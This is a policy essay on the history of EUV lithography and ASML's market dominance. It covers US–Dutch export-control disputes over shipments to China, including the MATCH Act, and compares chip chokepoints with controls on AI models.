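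Cymer passed 10 watts this way in 2013. Hecht puts that result before ASML's purchase of Cymer closed in May of that year, although Hacker's account implies that the purchase paid for the change to two pulses. ASML's money probably went into making the two-pulse method work at full scale, with lasers from Trumpf. The target was 250 watts, about 6,000 times the output of the Engineering Test Stand's source when the Test Stand made its first images. At that power, the machine can print 125 wafers an hour. It uses 50,000 droplets a second, each yielding about 5 thousandths of a joule of EUV light.

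Engineers in San Diego did much of the work on the hardest remaining problem, but they finished it about a decade after EUV LLC closed. ASML obtained that work by buying their company for about $2.5 billion, and it is still developing the same design. *ASML snubs Elon Musk-backed particle accelerator chipmaking tech* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the company is aiming for 1,000 watts from tin and has decided against using a particle accelerator.

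### Customers' money and customers' factories

By 2012 ASML was short of cash, and its three largest customers agreed to pay for EUV research in return for shares. Intel committed $4 billion, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. Together they received 23% of the company. If Nikon had already left in 2011, the deal cannot have driven it out, but it made a comeback much less likely because the customers a rival would have needed now owned part of ASML.

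TSMC's engineers mattered as much as its money. TSMC had seen ASML's machine at IMEC, where companies can test equipment in near-factory conditions without giving away their secrets, while Canon and Nikon mostly kept their research to themselves. From 2014 Apple was pressing TSMC for better chips, and TSMC's engineers worked with ASML's until the machine could process 500 wafers a day for a month. That is a sixth of the output of a machine printing 125 an hour without stopping, but it was enough to plan a factory around. The engineers also halved the size of the tin droplets without losing any light, and the smaller droplets kept the mirror clean for longer.

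Intel did more than any other company to start EUV development but was late to benefit from it. It tried to keep using its DUV machines by printing each layer in several passes. Pat Gelsinger, then its chief executive, told Patel in an earlier interview, "We were betting against it. How stupid could we be?" Miller judged Intel less harshly because, until about 2015, nobody could be sure that EUV would work at a reasonable price. Intel began using EUV in production only in 2023. VerWey calls Intel the primary reason for ASML's monopoly, which is fair for the years up to 2001 and for the 2012 investment, but TSMC and Samsung were the customers that got the machine into factories.

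The market may have been too small for two makers in any case. Guo reports that ASML spent more than $6 billion on bringing EUV from prototype to factory. Customers had 127 of its latest-generation EUV machines in use at the end of 2021, so development cost about $47 million for each machine, which sold for around $150 million. If a rival had spent as much and taken half the sales, each company would have had to recover about $94 million a machine, on top of the cost of parts.

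ASML is still the only maker of the latest EUV machines, which cost up to $400 million each, according to Ars Technica's *Top chipmakers embrace ASML's $400M machines, agree to crucial chipmaking change* (2026). Canon is trying to avoid EUV with a machine that stamps patterns onto the wafer, according to The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*.

### How $250 million could matter in a $20 billion project

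Hacker cites estimates that the industry had spent more than $20 billion on EUV by 2014. The $250 million that EUV LLC's members committed is 1.25% of $20 billion, or a little under 2% after adjusting for inflation.

But investors decided on each round of funding by looking at the results of the previous one. A small sum from Intel kept the laboratories' teams together in 1996, and by 2001 they had a machine that could print chip patterns, which gave companies a reason to put their next billion into EUV and drop its rivals. If the teams had dispersed, much of the $20 billion might have gone to electron-based lithography or to extending DUV, or arrived years later.

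This argument explains the survival of EUV as a technology better than it explains ASML's monopoly, because the proof that EUV could print chip patterns was public and encouraged Nikon too. ASML's private advantage was its access to the laboratories' know-how and patents. That access helped, but ASML still had to spend 24 times the consortium's budget to get a product.

### If the government had decided differently

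If the Energy Department had kept ASML out in 1999, ASML would still have had EUCLIDES, Zeiss and the published research. But it might have kept working on electron-beam lithography for longer, and would have risked patent suits over any EUV machine it sold in the United States. SVG would have been the obvious licensee, but it would probably have struggled to fund the work. Its revenue was about $850 million a year, judging by Tinsley's share of it, while ASML was spending more than $1 billion a year on research alone by 2015. SVG was also already losing money, and chip sales fell by 32% after the dot-com crash of 2001. An American monopoly seems the least likely result. EUV would probably have arrived later, and quite possibly still from ASML, which could have bought SVG in 2001 anyway.

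Nikon had half the world market in the late 1990s and could have afforded a serious effort on EUV. If it had been let into EUV LLC, it might have given up electron lithography in 2001, as ASML did, instead of in 2005. Those four years are the best argument for the former head's view. But Nikon would still have chosen 157-nanometre light, lost its DUV customers to ASML and had less income to pay for the light source. It was only about a year behind ASML with its first EUV machines, and its exclusion does not explain why it fell so much further behind afterwards.

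A second maker would have been more likely if Nikon had been in EUV LLC, though Nikon would probably still have quit before 2019. If it had continued, there would have been a Dutch supplier and a Japanese one. Neither decision was likely to lead to an American machine.

### What public money could do

VerWey concludes that governments help a new technology most at the start, when they are least able to protect it. Trying to protect EUV in the early 1990s would have been premature and might have slowed the research. He thinks the best thing the US government did was to let its laboratory researchers work with EUV LLC, which cost it little. He also thinks policy had little or no effect on EUV's progress after about 2006.

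The date fits the history well, since ASML had shipped its prototypes by then and the remaining problems were power, reliability and cost. Albany is a small exception, because the state university college there used ASML's machine to make the first full-field EUV test chips in 2008. The finding also concerns how fast EUV matured, whereas the government made its main decisions about who would sell the machines between 1999 and 2001.

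Potter asks why so much American research ended in a Dutch product, and his history of the failed methods gives part of the answer. IBM alone spent an estimated $1 billion or more on X-ray lithography, which many people had for years considered the clear successor to optical lithography. SEMATECH's experts still ranked EUV last of four methods in 1997, so a government that funded only the favourite would have missed EUV. VerWey suggests that such a research programme needs $200–300 million a year for five to ten years, several times what EUV LLC spent. Backing all four methods on that scale would have cost between $4 billion and $12 billion, and three of them would have produced nothing that chip factories wanted for mass production.

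## Whether the United States lost control of the chokepoint

ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China, in large part because of American pressure. Whether the United States lost control depends on whether "control" means owning the company, hosting its factories, having legal power over its exports, or influencing the government that has that power. The United States has little control over ASML as an owner or host, but it has some legal power over the company's exports and a lot of influence over the Dutch government.

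A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain that has very few suppliers and no ready substitute, so whoever can withhold it has leverage. EUV lithography is a clear example, but it depends on other chokepoints. VerWey reports that ASML makes only about 15% of the machine in-house and relies on some 5,000 suppliers, including Zeiss for all the optics. A factory that uses the machine also needs mask inspection equipment, from KLA in the United States or Lasertec in Japan, and photoresist, which comes mostly from Japanese companies. Several governments, including the American one, could therefore interrupt EUV production.

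### Ownership and factories

The United States never had an EUV maker to lose, only the chance that SVG would become one.

American ownership of ASML would not have been enough to give the United States control of the chokepoint, because a machine shipped from Veldhoven needs a Dutch export licence regardless of who owns the company. Intel bought a large stake in ASML in 2012 but gained no say over licences. Washington benefits from the same principle with Cymer, an ASML subsidiary in San Diego, because US law covers whatever it ships from there.

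An American factory would have given Washington more power than American shareholders would have, because the government could have blocked the factory's exports. But the factory that ASML promised in 1999 was meant to supply its US customers. Even if ASML had kept the promise in full, a machine for a Chinese customer would probably still have come from Veldhoven.

### Three legal routes

The most direct way to stop a sale is for the Dutch government to refuse a licence. The Netherlands belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 countries, not including China, that agree on a list of goods with both civilian and military uses. The list includes EUV equipment, but each member decides for itself whether to license a particular sale.

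American law can also apply to goods made abroad. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign-made product needs a US licence to go to China if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of its value. An EUV machine cost upwards of €120 million in early 2020, so the threshold was about €30 million of controlled American content.

| US content in a €120 million machine | Share of value | US licence needed at a 25% threshold? | At a zero threshold? |
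|---|---|---|---|
| €1 million | 0.8% | No | Yes |
| €28 million | 23% | No | Yes |
| €32 million | 27% | Yes | Yes |
| €66 million | 55% | Yes | Yes |

Commerce Department auditors found that the American share of the EUV machine was below 25%, so Washington could not block a sale directly, according to *US officials 'pressed' Dutch government over ASML sales to China* (2020), a trade-press summary of a Reuters report. This contradicts VerWey, who writes that ASML's 1999 promise on American components guaranteed enough US content to meet the export-control thresholds.

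ASML may not have kept the promise, or it could have kept it and still stayed under the threshold if the 55% applied only to certain components. If those components made up 40% of the machine's value, for example, the American share of the whole would be 0.55 × 0.40, or 22%. Either way, the promise did not give the United States the legal power that VerWey describes.

The foreign direct product rule avoids this problem because it depends on how a company made a product rather than how much of it is American. The United States can claim authority over a foreign product if its maker used American software or technology, or a plant or major component that came from American technology. An ASML machine contains many computer chips, and most chip designers use American software. A broad version of the rule therefore covers almost any modern machine.

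The rule is hard to enforce because American officials do not control Dutch ports, so they have to threaten ASML. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* lists fines, seizure of assets and loss of access to American technology as possible penalties. Losing access to American technology would badly hurt ASML, because its light sources come from San Diego.

### The supposed Energy Department veto

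The known terms of the EUV LLC agreement do not support the popular explanation for American influence, that the Energy Department's old licence gives Washington a veto over ASML's exports. The free licence lets the department use the inventions but does not let it stop others from selling them. Using the department's march-in rights would only spread the technology further.

The patents would be a poor basis for a veto in any case. A US patent covers what people make, use or sell in the United States, or import into it, so it does not cover a machine that a Dutch company builds in Veldhoven and sends to Shanghai.

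The United States probably had no veto over ASML's sales, although ASML's own 1999 contract might contain a stronger clause. When American officials wanted to stop a sale, they counted the machine's American components and then lobbied the Dutch prime minister, which a veto would have made unnecessary.

### The machine that never reached China

ASML's planned sale of an EUV machine to a customer in China was the main test of American influence. In 2017 ASML expected new, government-backed Chinese chipmakers to spend €3 billion on lithography. The Dutch authorities then granted it a licence for the sale.

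American officials began their campaign after the Dutch had issued this licence. Because the audit had ruled out a direct block, they pressed the Dutch to consider the sale under the Wassenaar Arrangement. The campaign led up to a White House meeting where senior security advisers are believed to have raised the sale with Mark Rutte, the Dutch prime minister. Rutte reportedly received an intelligence report on the possible consequences of China acquiring the technology. After the visit, the Dutch government did not renew ASML's licence, and the machine was not shipped.

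American pressure probably stopped the sale, since the Dutch had been willing to license it before the Americans intervened. However, Reuters relied on unnamed sources for the details of the campaign, and the Dutch may have had security concerns of their own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, confirms that ASML has still not shipped an EUV machine to China.

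The episode also shows how weak the American legal position was. Washington wanted to reverse a decision that its Dutch ally had already made, and it succeeded because the Dutch agreed. Agreeing cost them fairly little at the time. In October 2019, ASML reported quarterly revenue of about €160 million from Chinese customers. In 2025 the average was about €2.7 billion a quarter, based on figures in IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026).

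### From EUV to DUV

In October 2022 the United States imposed much broader controls on chips and chipmaking equipment for China. Bradford, Li and Waxman (2025), in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, call them an "economic bomb." In 2023 the Netherlands limited exports of some DUV machines under American pressure. According to ChinaTalk, the US government has not substantively updated its own controls since December 2024.

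Two gaps remain. ASML can still sell China some immersion DUV machines, the type with water between the lens and the wafer. It can also service machines in Chinese factories that make advanced chips, which matters a great deal because the machines need constant calibration and new parts. US rules forbid Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA to do the same, and American companies resent the difference.

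Congress is now trying to close both gaps. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act* (2026), or MATCH Act, would give allies 150 days, extendable once by 90 days, to adopt controls as strict as America's. If they did not, US agencies would have to impose American controls on the allies' equipment. The version introduced in April 2026 would lower the de minimis threshold to zero and extend US authority to foreign products containing chips that were presumably designed or made with American technology. It would also let agencies restrict the use of essential components already under US jurisdiction, which could include Cymer's light sources.

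Lawmakers have since softened the bill. *US Bill Targeting Chinese Chipmaking Scaled Back Under Pressure*, a Reuters report, says they removed some restrictions after allies and American technology companies objected, but kept a countrywide restriction on ASML's immersion DUV machines. The earlier text banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted tools in China, but Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that they would now need US permission instead.

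The bill was not yet law in early December 2026, but it looked likely to pass. House and Senate leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave his support on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

The Dutch government accepts some controls but wants to decide on licences itself, case by case. *Dutch PM to Press Trump on MATCH Act* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the Dutch foreign ministry called the bill's reach "unacceptable between partners" and that Prime Minister Rob Jetten planned to raise it with President Trump at the G20 summit. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, estimated that a full ban on servicing in China could cut the company's revenue by 14–15% and its operating income by 16–17%.

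ChinaTalk compares the dispute to one in 1982, when the Reagan administration ordered American companies and their European subsidiaries to stop work on a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told the companies to continue, and Reagan withdrew the order a few months later. ChinaTalk doubts that the Dutch would defy Washington in the same way, because the pipeline mattered to Europe's energy security while the MATCH Act mainly threatens the income of a few companies. That seems right, though ASML matters more to the Netherlands than any pipeline contractor did to its own country.

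ChinaTalk also says the bill would make the controls nearly permanent, because a president could no longer relax them at will. This is an overstatement, at least for the version introduced in the House, which would expire after five years.

The bill suggests that Congress no longer thinks American influence over the Dutch is enough. It would turn that influence into a legal claim, which might well work. But each use of the claim would give ASML a reason to buy fewer American parts and the Dutch government a reason to resist the next request.

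### China's search for a substitute

The chokepoint would end if China could build its own EUV machines. Reuters reported in December 2025 that China had a prototype. In October 2026 Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing its own EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). Jo (2026), in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide*, doubted that China was close to catching up.

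The same month, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that the company claims to get 90% of it from Chinese suppliers and that the light source is three to five years from mass production. Its output of 15 watts is 6% of the 250 watts ASML needed for a factory machine. Cymer passed 10 watts in 2013, and the first EUV chips went on sale six years later. At the same pace, China would have EUV chips on sale in about 2032.

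That is only a rough guide. Chinese engineers should be faster than Cymer because they know that the method works and can study published research and patents. But they also have to replace Zeiss, Trumpf and many other suppliers at the same time, which should slow them down. The start-up's light source also may not be China's best.

China is closer with DUV. *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (Li, 2026) reports that by July 2026 China had begun producing its own immersion machines for limited commercial use. But the flagship machine from Huawei-funded suppliers uses lenses that Zeiss sells only to ASML, according to *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites the Financial Times. China will probably struggle to build many of these machines until it can make the lenses itself.

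*Baumgartner Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Tighten Controls on Sensitive Chipmaking Equipment*, from Rep. Baumgartner's office, applies the word "chokepoint" to immersion DUV as well. The term fits less well there because Nikon has also made immersion DUV machines, China has begun to make them, and Chinese memory-chip makers have stockpiled enough of ASML's for three years of expansion.

Dassen argues that the MATCH Act would only push China to develop its own machines faster. ASML has an interest in saying so, and China started its DUV programme while ASML was still selling it immersion machines. But a ban probably would speed up China's development, because a Chinese factory that can buy from ASML has little reason to risk its production on an untested local machine.

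The effect of a servicing ban is also uncertain. IO+ reports that without ASML's maintenance, output quality in Chinese factories would decline within 12 to 18 months. ChinaTalk points out that most of the engineers who service the machines in China are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be harder to get than engineers, though a Beijing company, RSLaser, might be able to supply the lasers for DUV machines.

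### The comparison with AI

The most advanced AI chips all depend on EUV, so debates about AI often involve ASML. The MATCH Act's opening findings state that AI is transforming military affairs and that the United States and its allies have an advantage in the equipment AI depends on. The sponsors infer that keeping this equipment from China will help preserve a lead in AI. ChinaTalk, arguing more modestly, expects the bill to slow China's chipmaking but not stop it. Bradford and colleagues conclude instead that ASML gives Europe "great leverage" of its own in a contest that people usually describe as one between the United States and China.

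These arguments are fairly sound about the machines themselves. Their main weakness is that AI progress depends on more than the number and quality of chips. Bradford and colleagues note that the Chinese company DeepSeek claimed to match ChatGPT's results with about 2,000 of Nvidia's less powerful chips, whereas OpenAI had reportedly used 10,000 of the most advanced ones.

VerWey draws lessons from EUV LLC for emerging technologies in general. He argues for early support, partly because a technology is usually in the hands of industry by the time it seems worth protecting. He recommends open research facilities and partnerships with companies.

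EUV is a weak analogy for the risk that the United States could lose AI by sharing research with foreigners, as it supposedly lost EUV, partly because AI models are much easier to copy. An EUV machine weighs about 200 tons and travels in 40 containers, so nobody can smuggle one, and a buyer who somehow obtained one would still need ASML's engineers and parts. Chips are easier to move, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has acknowledged that people smuggle computers containing his company's chips into China. A trained AI model is a computer file, and anyone who steals it can run it without help from the company that made it, given enough chips.

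However, a company that keeps its model on its own servers can cut off a user immediately, which is more control than ASML has over a machine it has sold. ChinaTalk lists revoked access to Fable, a model from the American company Anthropic, among allies' existing grievances against the United States.

AI models also develop faster than lithography machines. EUV took 22 years to get from the founding of the consortium to the first products, so American officials could begin their campaign in 2018 and still be in time. The MATCH Act would give allies up to 240 days to change their rules, which is a short time in lithography, but AI companies often release more than one generation of models in that time. Controls on individual models would be out of date by the time governments agreed on them, which is a good reason to control chips and machines instead.

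The government's bargaining position is also different with AI. In 1999 it could set conditions for ASML because federal laboratories had the expertise ASML wanted, although the United States had no strong company of its own to build the machine. Private companies fund and own most of the leading AI research and do it in their own laboratories, so officials have no equivalent of the CRADA to attach conditions to. But many of the leading companies are American and work in the United States, where Congress can regulate them directly.
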